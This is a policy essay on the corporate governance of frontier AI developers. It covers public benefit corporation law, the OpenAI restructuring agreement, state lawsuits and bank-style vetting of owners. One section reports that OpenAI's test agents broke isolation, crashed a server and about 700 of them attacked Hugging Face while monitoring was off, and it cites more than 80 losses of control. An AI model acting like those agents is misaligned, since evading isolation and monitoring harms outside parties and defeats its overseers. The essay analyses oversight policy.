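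The plaintiffs later argued that nothing showed the committee had done any balancing. Cook replied that they could have demanded the company's records before suing but had not. He read the "ordinary, sound judgment" test as a test for corporate waste, which in practice means the company gave something away for nothing, whereas MPower had received cash it urgently needed.

In *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, Delaware corporate lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026) conclude that section 365(b) works as a statutory business judgment rule. They advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each interest. This may lead some directors to think harder about the public, but a board can produce the same minutes whichever way it decides.

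The ruling also protects whoever gains control. The plaintiffs had accused the funds of helping the directors breach their duties. Cook held that this claim failed too, because section 365(b) deems the directors to have satisfied those duties. Some of Delaware's other protections for directors may leave those who helped them liable. A buyer who takes over a PBC with the approval of an informed, disinterested board may therefore be safer from lawsuits than one who takes over an ordinary company.

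In another respect, the ruling makes capture easier to resist. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 case, an ordinary corporation's board must seek the best price reasonably available when it sells control. Cook held that PBC directors have no such obligation. The board of a frontier developer that is a PBC could therefore reject the highest bidder because of that bidder's ties to a foreign state and sell to someone more likely to keep the models secure. He left open whether courts reviewing a sale of control should still ask if the board's balancing of interests fell outside a range of reasonableness. That test would give courts a rough standard, although he thought these plaintiffs would almost certainly have failed it as well.

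### Reports that few companies publish

A Delaware PBC's board sets the objectives for the report that section 366 requires, chooses the standards for measuring progress and assesses the results. It doesn't have to publish the report or let an outsider check it. Some other states are stricter. The N.Y. Business Corporation Law requires a benefit corporation to report every year, post the report on its website and name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of its shares, which could help outsiders notice a gradual takeover. The Arizona Legislature's *Preparation of annual benefit report* requires companies to describe any circumstances that hindered them in creating a public benefit.

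Many benefit corporations seem to ignore their reporting duties. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, found from hand-collected data that fewer than 10 per cent of early benefit corporations had complied. Few states had set a specific penalty for failing to report. Wilburn and Wilburn (2019), in *Benefit Corporations*, looked for reports on the websites of 1,530 benefit corporations. Most had published none, and many had no website. The excellent reports came from companies that had taken up social responsibility before becoming benefit corporations or had held a B Corp certificate.

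Companies without websites are probably small, so these figures may have little relevance to a developer with thousands of staff. Delaware's record is harder to study. The Grunin Center verified close to 7,000 benefit corporations in places with usable public data, but could not find a comprehensive public list for Delaware. A conscientious company can publish more than the law requires, but the usual advice to start-ups is not to. Cooley GO, a law firm's website for founders, recommends keeping first reports "minimally scoped for compliance".

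### Leaving the form

Delaware once made it hard to become a PBC or to stop being one. Under the 2013 act, a company needed the approval of 90 per cent of its shares to become a PBC, and the legislature lowered this to two-thirds in 2015. Leaving also took two-thirds. The original act, on the Delaware General Assembly website, gave shareholders who opposed entry appraisal rights, which let them have a court set a fair price for their shares and make the company pay it. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still listed a section on these votes and rights.

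In 2020 the legislature removed the special votes and the appraisal rights. A company can now become a public benefit corporation, or stop being one, by an ordinary charter amendment, which takes only a simple majority. Easier entry probably persuaded some companies to try the form, but a controlling shareholder with a compliant board can now abolish the balancing duty whenever it becomes inconvenient.

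Elon Musk's xAI was briefly a Nevada benefit corporation, so Delaware's amendments did not apply to it. Peterson, in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, explained that the structure allowed xAI to put its effect on society ahead of its obligations to shareholders. According to The Decoder, Nevada law also required xAI to publish a report every year. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing a CNBC investigation, reports that xAI gave up the status in May 2024 without having delivered any of these reports.

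Hardly anyone noticed that xAI had stopped being a public benefit corporation. A year later one of Musk's lawyers still described it as one, and Fortune (2025) still listed it among the AI companies that had chosen the form. MediaPost reports that xAI began running dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis data centre a month after the change. There is no evidence that one led to the other, and a public benefit corporation's board could easily have defended the turbines as part of a reasonable balance. The exit is better evidence that such commitments may not last, since xAI's ended after about a year, before any outsider had a chance to object.

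### The case for the present law

Frontier developers need a lot of capital, and investors may avoid a company if anyone affected by its products could sue its directors. Fortune reported that Sam Altman told reporters in 2025 it would "maybe be easier" to raise money if OpenAI were a "fully normal company". According to the Grunin Center, OpenAI's earlier cap on returns also risked deterring investors. If stricter duties led founders to choose ordinary corporations instead, the public would lose even the modest benefits of the PBC.

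Supporters of the present law also argue that directors would be less accountable if everyone affected by their decisions could sue. Almost any decision about a powerful model helps some people and harms others, so directors could defend each choice by pointing to whichever group it helped, and shareholders would find it harder to hold them to account for incompetence. This is a good reason not to let everyone sue over a vague duty, but it is also an argument against the vague duty itself, since a founder who captures a PBC can already defend most decisions by appealing to one of the three interests.

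### Possible amendments

The legislature could let the state attorney general sue on the public's behalf without owning shares. Attorneys general already supervise charities. The Grunin Center warns that their offices have limited capacity and that OpenAI's size and visibility probably explain much of the attention it received. These concerns matter less for frontier developers, because there are few of them and all are prominent. The attorney general would also need a right to inspect company records, since the MPower plaintiffs failed partly because they lacked facts. Unless the legislature changed section 365(b), the attorney general would lose to the same defence. The greater danger is that an elected official who can sue over a vague duty can also threaten to sue in order to get favours.

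Giving beneficiaries standing to sue would avoid relying on one official to enforce the company's purpose, but a frontier model might affect nearly everyone, so almost anyone might qualify. A competitor could sue to delay a release, or a foreign government could pay someone to do so. A narrower right for employees seems more useful, because they are more likely to know if a founder has ordered a private copy of a model.

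Audited benefit reports would make false claims riskier, but if the board still chose the standards, an auditor could only confirm that the company had met its own tests. OpenAI has promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware a public report every year, but the Grunin Center notes that the agreements set no metrics. A statute could instead require companies to report facts that an auditor can check, such as who holds large stakes and who has used models without the normal safeguards. It would also need to penalize companies that file nothing. Even then, auditors who check once a year would discover a stolen model too late to get it back.

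If companies needed approval to stop being PBCs, xAI would have had to explain itself first. The simplest version would be to restore Delaware's two-thirds vote, but its effect would depend on who holds the company's votes. If Meta and SpaceX were PBCs, Mark Zuckerberg could not take Meta out of the form alone with his roughly 61 per cent of the votes, but Musk could take SpaceX out with his 82 per cent. Requiring approval from a court or an attorney general would constrain both. The rule would also have to cover mergers, asset sales, moves to another state and changes to the stated benefit. Otherwise a company could remain a PBC but replace its commitment to safe AI with an unrelated purpose. A permanent commitment would deter some founders, so a legislature would probably have to make the form compulsory for frontier developers.

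The law could tell directors which interest comes first instead of asking them to balance several. There is some precedent for this. Murray notes that the statutes for low-profit limited liability companies, a form designed to attract money from charitable foundations, are the clearest in putting social purpose above profit. Delaware News (2025) reported that OpenAI has also agreed to a structure that puts safety and security first. Such a rule would help a board refuse investors who wanted a premature release, but it would help less against a founder who believes, or claims to believe, that humanity is safest with her in charge.

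The priority would have to be specific enough for a judge to apply. For example, a statute could require a board to get written approval from its disinterested directors before letting anyone, including the chief executive, use the company's most capable models without the normal safeguards and logs. A judge could then check the approval and the logs to decide whether the board had broken the rule, without weighing investors' profits against the good of humanity.

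## Attorneys general and courts: the OpenAI restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, so two state attorneys general had a power over it that no official has over an ordinary PBC. In October 2025 they used that power to settle how a nonprofit would control the company after a restructuring. On paper, OpenAI's directors must now put safety before profit, and a committee outside the company can stop it from releasing a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than nine months after this arrangement began.

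### Why the state supervises charities

A charity has no owners. The people who run it hold its assets for a public purpose, and the beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too loosely defined to protect that purpose themselves, so the state does. In California the attorney general supervises charitable trusts and makes sure charities follow their founding documents. This authority extends to charities from other states that operate or hold assets in California. The California Department of Justice (2025) relied on it in its memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The statute that grants this authority also covers "public benefit corporations", but in California that term ordinarily means a kind of nonprofit, so being a for-profit PBC does not bring a company under the statute.

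OpenAI's founders incorporated it as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's voters elect the state's attorney general, who represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In OpenAI's case, those beneficiaries are everyone in the world.

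### From the 2023 dismissal to the restructuring

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board governed it. That board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, directors of the nonprofit then quit or lost influence. The 2025 agreement gives the nonprofit more formal rights, but their value depends on whether its directors could withstand similar pressure.

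In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, hired a financial adviser and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under pressure from both, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control and that the for-profit part would become a public benefit corporation (PBC).

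Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity. CalMatters describes the precedent, in which Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. An independent charity would have been free of OpenAI's management but would have had no say over the models. The attorneys general chose to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge. It received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time.

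### What OpenAI agreed to

The California memorandum is dated 27 October 2025. Delaware published its decision not to object the next day, with largely the same conditions.

The Foundation holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out that this power is not exclusive. Other shareholders might therefore vote out a director the Foundation wanted to keep, but they could not choose the replacement. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or, with an exception for some Class B shares, create new stock that votes on directors.

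These terms make it hard to buy control of OpenAI. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that evidence at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company included texts in which he and Mark Zuckerberg discussed trying to buy it together. They would now have to persuade the Foundation's board, however much they offered investors. A government that took a small stake would also have to persuade the board to gain control. OpenAI has proposed that the Trump administration take such stakes in several AI companies. But anyone who wins over the board also gains control of the company. The board may give up the Foundation's Class N shares whenever it chooses, and the memorandum has no rule on how the Foundation's directors are chosen.

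The mission clause keeps the purpose in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation and gives the company the same one. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. The omission may reflect the company's priorities, but it does not change the company's legal purpose, although critics have treated it as a change of mission. The filing covers 2024, and the memorandum refers to the certificate, which Delaware reads as including the safe development of AI.

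On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests, which an ordinary PBC's directors have to balance against the public's. This is the strongest duty in the agreement, and it prevents directors from using shareholders' interests as their usual excuse for a premature release. But the memorandum doesn't define a safety or security issue, so the board might treat a risky decision as a commercial one. A director who sincerely believes that humanity benefits most from getting powerful AI quickly can also approve the same release while considering only the mission.

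The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. OpenAI agreed to give it, by contract, "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require precautions, up to halting the release of a model, even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

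The explicit power to halt covers releases, so it would not apply if a chief executive obtained a private copy of a model without safeguards. Kolter would probably learn of the copy only if somebody told the board. The broader approval right might cover the copy, depending on the wording of a contract that OpenAI has not published.

Other clauses are meant to give the Foundation some independence. Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The company must supply, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's view prevails if they disagree. Most of the company's directors must be people whom the company's own board judges to be independent, meaning that they are not employees and have no interest that could compromise their judgment.

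Senior managers are to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's directors is to do so twice a year. The Foundation must also give him at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. An incomplete notice does not count. He cannot veto these changes himself, but the notice period gives him time to prepare a case, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

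Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and the attorney general reserved all his rights, so he can still use his ordinary powers over charities. But the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and applies only to its two parties. An employee or a member of the public who notices a violation can report it to the attorney general, who decides whether to act.

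### The first year

In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) compared OpenAI's conduct with each commitment. The best evidence that the committee works is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May. He said that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody at OpenAI had pushed back. That is more than most boards of PBCs can show. But he did not say which models were involved or how long the delays lasted. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything that management badly wanted to refuse.

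The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. By September the Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. This description is odd, because the Foundation can overrule the PBC on safety. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to the staff it reasonably needs, so if the committee has none, its directors have probably not insisted on getting any.

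OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second separate director on 9 September 2026, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*, about six weeks before the deadline. He and Kolter are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation owns far more than the 2 per cent of shares that Delaware requires to sue the company's directors for ignoring the mission, but nine of the 11 people voting on whether to sue would be potential defendants. Those nine would also be voting on their own seats if the Foundation considered replacing the company's board.

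Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public. These ties do not prove that anyone put their own financial interests first, but the memorandum lets the board judge its own members' independence, so outsiders have to rely on the board's judgment.

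### The Hugging Face attack as a test

The attack tested whether the committee could deal with danger inside the company, before any release. Not For Private Gain lists several points at which someone could have intervened. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation but had been communicating on a message board since 12 May. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed such evaluations three days later. About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's systems for monitoring the agents' reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved, and the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

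Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack. If staff reported the earlier incidents and the committee let the evaluations continue, it showed poor judgment. If staff did not report them, the committee had no chance to use its power to object. Either way, a committee that depends on managers to report problems will learn of them late, or when managers decide they matter.

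OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could have cleared this up. The company had not published one by September and does not appear to have done so since, although the agreement's anniversary passed in late October. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI may argue that it still has time. Most of what the public knows about the committee's use of its powers comes from testimony in a lawsuit that OpenAI tried to have thrown out.

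### Investigations and a lawsuit

State attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI as a consumer business before the Hugging Face attack. Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, reported a subpoena in June about matters such as advertising, health data and the treatment of minors. After the attack, California and Delaware, which had negotiated the restructuring, began separate inquiries. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and then issued a subpoena, which he made public on 1 October, according to Grande (2026), in *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that Delaware had also issued a subpoena.

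California sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them without proper oversight, in an environment with flaws they could exploit. It says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering the subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

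That accusation suggests that the memorandum's information rights are too weak. Bonta had a right to quarterly meetings and to "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, yet he needed subpoenas, and he says even those did not get him the facts. The memorandum requires OpenAI to hand over the contract behind the committee's approval right, but not to report incidents. A clause requiring the company to report every loss of control within a few days would have been more useful than the meetings.

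OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

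The suit makes two claims, one under California's law against unfair business practices and one for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. Neither depends on OpenAI's history as a charity. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by two defendants, the penalties would come to

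80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which would hardly trouble a company worth hundreds of billions. Courts can count violations in other ways that produce much larger sums, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, alleging that they had "stolen a charity" and enriched themselves by moving to a for-profit structure. He asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and undo the restructuring.

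The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland deliberated for about 90 minutes and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. She dismissed Musk's claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment because he had filed them too late, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Musk said he would appeal.

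The ruling therefore leaves open whether the move to a for-profit structure betrayed the charity's purpose and whether OpenAI owed Musk anything. The company's lawyers argued that his donations came without a promise to remain a nonprofit, and that he had tried to gain control of a for-profit OpenAI and left when he failed. Charity law mostly reserves enforcement for attorneys general, with exceptions for people who have a special interest, such as a charity's directors and some donors. Musk's case reached a jury, but because it was dismissed as filed too late, it gives little support to other donors who want to sue.

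The deadline for suing is itself a serious obstacle. OpenAI changed in steps: it began as a research charity, added a subsidiary, and then took on very large outside investors. A donor who sues at the first step can show little harm, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the steps add up. The jury found that Musk knew as early as 2021 of the conduct he complained about. Attorneys general avoid much of this difficulty if a company must notify them before each step.

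Musk's motives were also a problem. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", and Musk did own a rival developer. People rich enough to fight a frontier developer in court will often have a commercial reason to do so. They may still be right about the law, but relying on them is a poor basis for a system of enforcement. A judge may also hesitate to order drastic remedies. When Musk asked for an injunction to stop the conversion before trial, Gonzalez Rogers called such orders "extraordinary and rarely granted".

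### OpenAI's account and its critics'

OpenAI maintains that nothing essential has changed, because a nonprofit board still runs it and the mission is the same. It can point out that the restructuring made the Foundation very rich, with a stake that had grown to around $200 billion by 2026. OpenAI expects the Foundation to spend at least $1 billion in a year on medical research, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. Law professors Daniel Hemel and John Coates testified at the trial that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm formed with Microsoft. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the nonprofit form had made it hard for OpenAI to raise capital and pay staff in shares.

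OpenAI also says it has given up something for safety. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", in the words of Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. This pause is probably the best evidence for the company's side, but it came after the attack became public and California began investigating, so the threat of legal action may have influenced the decision as much as the mission did.

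Critics think the company controls the Foundation, whatever the documents provide. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people serve on both boards. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted a more independent safety committee. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the deal, considered the result much better than OpenAI's first plan, mainly because of the safety duty and the committee's powers, but still contrary to the charity's purpose.

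Both accounts fit most of the record. They differ on what nine people with seats on both boards would do if safety required them to give up a great deal of money while nobody outside was watching. There is no public example of such a situation yet. The critics have the better argument about how to design a law, because a law should not depend on what those nine people would choose.

### Developers that never were charities

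*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe their purpose as benefiting humanity. But no charity controls Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so they have no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Jennings and Bonta could bargain with OpenAI because it wanted to restructure and they could have gone to court to stop it. xAI did not need to bargain with anybody when it gave up its status as a benefit corporation.

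Other developers could copy much of the agreement voluntarily. The memorandum cites section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law as the basis for the duty to consider only the mission, and any Delaware company can put a similar clause in its charter. The charter could also give an outside body the right to appoint directors and approve releases. But the company would have to find or create that body, and shareholders could normally amend the charter later unless the body had a veto. OpenAI's version is more durable because a state agreed to it and can sue over it.

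Ordinary business law already applies to every developer that operates in California. Although xAI had never been a charity, Bonta opened an investigation in January 2026 into sexual images that people had made with its model Grok, according to the California Department of Justice. These powers are useful once a company has harmed or misled someone, but they are little help against a founder who quietly takes over a safety committee or an investor who gains influence over the board, since neither has to deceive a customer or injure the public until much later.

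A legislature could write the useful parts of the agreement into a statute for all frontier developers, and OpenAI's first year under it suggests some changes. The safety committee's authority should extend to training and internal testing. It should have its own staff and hear about incidents directly from the people who discover them. Most members of the body that appoints the company's directors should not also be directors. The attorney general should routinely get incident reports, and a change of control should require prior approval if 21 days is too short to investigate a buyer.

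A statute would also replace a private negotiation with a public one. The first promise in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the document goes on to discuss jobs and tax revenue. Bonta had reason to care about these. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. He sued OpenAI anyway, but an attorney general who negotiates with one company at a time can give up a safeguard to keep a headquarters in the state, and his successor might be more willing to do so.

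## Government approval of new owners and managers

Bank regulators in the United States and the UK can stop an unsuitable buyer from taking control of a bank, but California's attorney general has no such power over OpenAI. A dishonest owner can ruin depositors who had no part in choosing him, and people outside an AI company could likewise be harmed by an owner they did not choose. Rules like those for banks would stop some attempts to buy control of a frontier developer, but most such rules do little about a founder who already has control.

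### Deals, owners and managers

Regulators use three tests that are easy to confuse because one takeover can involve all of them. The first is approval of a change in control, which a buyer must get before completing a deal that would raise their influence above a certain level. The second is the owner's fitness, where the regulator assesses the buyer's honesty, record and finances, and could reassess them years later. The third is whether a manager is fit for a particular job, so a chief executive may need approval even if they own no shares.

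Lawmakers usually require approval for purchases that reach a set percentage of a company's votes, a threshold that is easy to measure but also easy to stay just below. Many add a vaguer standard, such as "significant influence", which is harder to avoid but leaves investors less sure whether they need to file. For managers, lawmakers list the jobs that need approval, but such a list can miss a powerful adviser who has no title.

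### How bank regulators vet owners and managers

The US Change in Bank Control Act covers anyone who wants the power to vote 25 per cent or more of any class of a bank's shares, or to direct its management or policies. According to the manual *Change in Bank Control* (2023) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the OCC presumes that a holder of 10 per cent can direct the bank if the shares are publicly registered or nobody else holds more. People who act together count as one buyer, and the OCC presumes that close relatives act together.

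The buyer must file at least 60 days before the deal. The OCC then investigates the buyer's competence, experience, integrity and finances, and can refuse on any of these grounds. It can also refuse if the deal would harm competition or the deposit insurance fund, or if the buyer withholds information. Extensions can bring the review to 180 days, but if the OCC misses its deadline, the buyer may complete the deal.

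A buyer of between 10 and 25 per cent of a bank's shares can usually avoid the full review by promising to stay passive. The OCC generally accepts written promises to have at most one representative on the board, to limit contact with managers to what is customary for shareholders, and to have any shares at or above the 10 per cent level voted in the same proportions as everyone else's. A similar option would let an AI developer raise money quickly from investors who only want a return.

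Companies that invest in banks face a broader test, which asks if they exercise a "controlling influence" over management or policies. Shearman's *Federal Reserve Board Adopts Final Control Regulation* (2020) explains that this depends on the facts of each case, so the Federal Reserve adopted presumptions that combine shareholdings with other ties. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021), these include the amount of business the two companies do:

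| Investor's share of any class of votes | Business with the investor that triggers a presumption of control, as a share of the company's annual revenues or expenses |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent or more | 10 per cent |
| 10 per cent or more | 5 per cent |
| 15 per cent or more | 2 per cent |

An investor with 5 per cent also triggers the presumption if its representatives make up a quarter of the board or one of its employees is the chief executive. The Federal Reserve can then order the investor to end the relationship or apply for permission to keep it, according to US regulations reproduced on the website CustomsMobile.

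Under the UK's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a buyer needs approval to acquire 10 per cent or more of the shares or votes in a financial firm or its parent. A smaller holding also needs approval if it gives significant influence over management. The Financial Conduct Authority's guidance, *Prudential Assessment of Acquisitions and Increases in Control* (2024), lists signs of such influence, including a right to appoint a director, a veto over strategy, and large, regular transactions with the firm. The authority also considers whether the board almost always follows an investor's advice, which could reveal influence held without formal powers.

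Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, a regulator must approve people before they take certain senior jobs. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The firm must also check at least once a year that its senior managers are still fit for their roles. A version for AI developers could make a named executive accountable for model security. The yearly check would be weaker at a company whose founder controls the board, because the people doing it would owe their jobs to the founder they were assessing.

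### National security reviews

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Most filings are voluntary, but the committee can open a review itself, even after a deal has closed. This power never expires, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). The committee has 45 days for a review and normally up to 45 more for an investigation. If it cannot resolve its concerns, it can refer the deal to the President, who can block it or order the investor to sell.

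CFIUS can also review some non-controlling investments in companies with certain sensitive technologies or personal data, such as investments that give the investor a board or observer seat or access to non-public technical information. A frontier developer would probably be such a company.

The UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* covers buyers of any nationality and applies when a buyer's stake rises above 25 or 50 per cent or reaches 75 per cent. It also applies when a buyer gains "material influence" over a company's policy, which can exist at a low shareholding, according to HSF Kramer's *Updated UK National Security Act 2021 what investors need to know* (2021). Under the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, AI is one of 17 sectors in which buyers who cross the main thresholds need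 approval before completing the deal. Ministers can call in other deals for review even if no one has notified them.

Both governments intervene in only a small fraction of deals. In 2025 investors sent CFIUS 207 full notices and 140 short declarations. It investigated 114 of the notices and cleared 15 after adopting security conditions. Investors withdrew 61 notices, refiled 51 of them and abandoned the other ten deals. Over the ten years to 2025, investors filed 2,263 notices and presidents decided nine cases.

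According to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), the UK government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, called in 60 deals, imposed conditions on eight and blocked one. Five of those nine orders involved buyers with links to the UK, so the law constrains domestic buyers too. AI was the fifth most common sector for call-ins in the previous year, according to Mondaq's *Developing trends from the latest annual report*.

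### An investor with 9.9 per cent

Suppose a cloud company buys 9.9 per cent of a private AI developer's votes (99 million out of 1,000 million). It also gets an observer seat on the board, which lets its representative attend meetings without voting. It receives convertible notes that it can exchange for 50 million new shares, and signs a ten-year contract to supply computing power for $3 billion a year, when the developer's total expenses are $20 billion. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024 while also supplying it with computing power.

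Bank rules do not apply to AI developers, but they show what a similar law might catch. FDIC (2024), guidance from the US deposit insurer, presumes that someone who buys convertible securities is buying voting shares. If the investor converts its notes, its share of the votes becomes

(99 + 50) / (1,000 + 50) = 14.2 per cent.

The contract makes up 15 per cent of the developer's expenses.

| Rule | Does it catch the investor? |
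|---|---|
| Change in Bank Control Act | Not by presumption if the founder holds more votes, because the developer is private. The regulator would have to show that the investor can direct the company. |
| Federal Reserve's test | Yes. The investor has more than 5 per cent of the votes and over 10 per cent of the developer's expenses. |
| UK rules for financial firms | Probably, if the contract and access to the board give it significant influence. |
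| UK investment act | Only if ministers call in the deal and find material influence. |
| CFIUS | Only if the investor is foreign. The observer seat could then be enough. |

If the investor and the developer are both American, none of these rules currently requires approval. The deal might require an antitrust filing, but that review would be about competition.

The Federal Reserve's test works best because it takes the contract into account. But the investor could keep the same contract and avoid the tiers, which start at 5 per cent, by holding only 4.9 per cent of the votes. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 5 per cent of the company was worth $42.6 billion, so an investor could have put in $40 billion and stayed below the lowest tier if every share carried one vote. A law for frontier developers should probably have a separate trigger for anyone who supplies a large share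 of the company's cash or computing power, regardless of how many votes they hold.

### Staff and licences without shares

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, and paid for a licence to its models. A rule based on shareholdings would not cover such a deal, even though Microsoft obtained the people and the technology. The UK's competition regulator treated the deal as a merger and cleared it that September, but it was assessing the effect on competition and not whether Microsoft was fit to control the models.

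The UK investment act could reach part of a deal like this. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) explains that the act covers gaining the ability to use an asset, or to direct or control its use. Ministers could probably call in an exclusive licence to a model with links to the UK. But the parties do not have to notify ministers of asset deals, so ministers might not hear about the licence in time.

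A possible remedy comes from bank law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency generally requires separate written approval when a new owner plans to sell all of a bank's assets or change its lines of business, even if the agency has already accepted the owner. The law could similarly require a frontier developer to get approval before giving anyone exclusive rights to its most capable model, or before agreeing to transfer most of the team that builds or secures it. The rule should apply to the agreement between the companies, since employees must remain free to resign.

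### Do the tests keep unfit owners out?

A low refusal rate could mean that a test deters bad buyers or that regulators approve almost everyone. Investors abandoned ten deals under CFIUS review in 2025, which might suggest deterrence, but some of those deals ended for commercial reasons. CFIUS must keep filings confidential, so outsiders usually cannot judge which buyers it should have stopped. For banks, the Federal Reserve has said that it will refuse deals likely to have serious harmful effects while keeping regulation of private transactions to a minimum, so a low refusal rate would not be surprising.

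Regulators sometimes refuse a buyer for lack of integrity. In *Lynda Jayne Croome* (2016), the FCA objected to a person who wanted 33 per cent of a wealth management firm, because she had withheld information or given only part of it. A regulator can thus catch a small buyer who submits incomplete information, but a foreign intelligence service would prepare its application more carefully.

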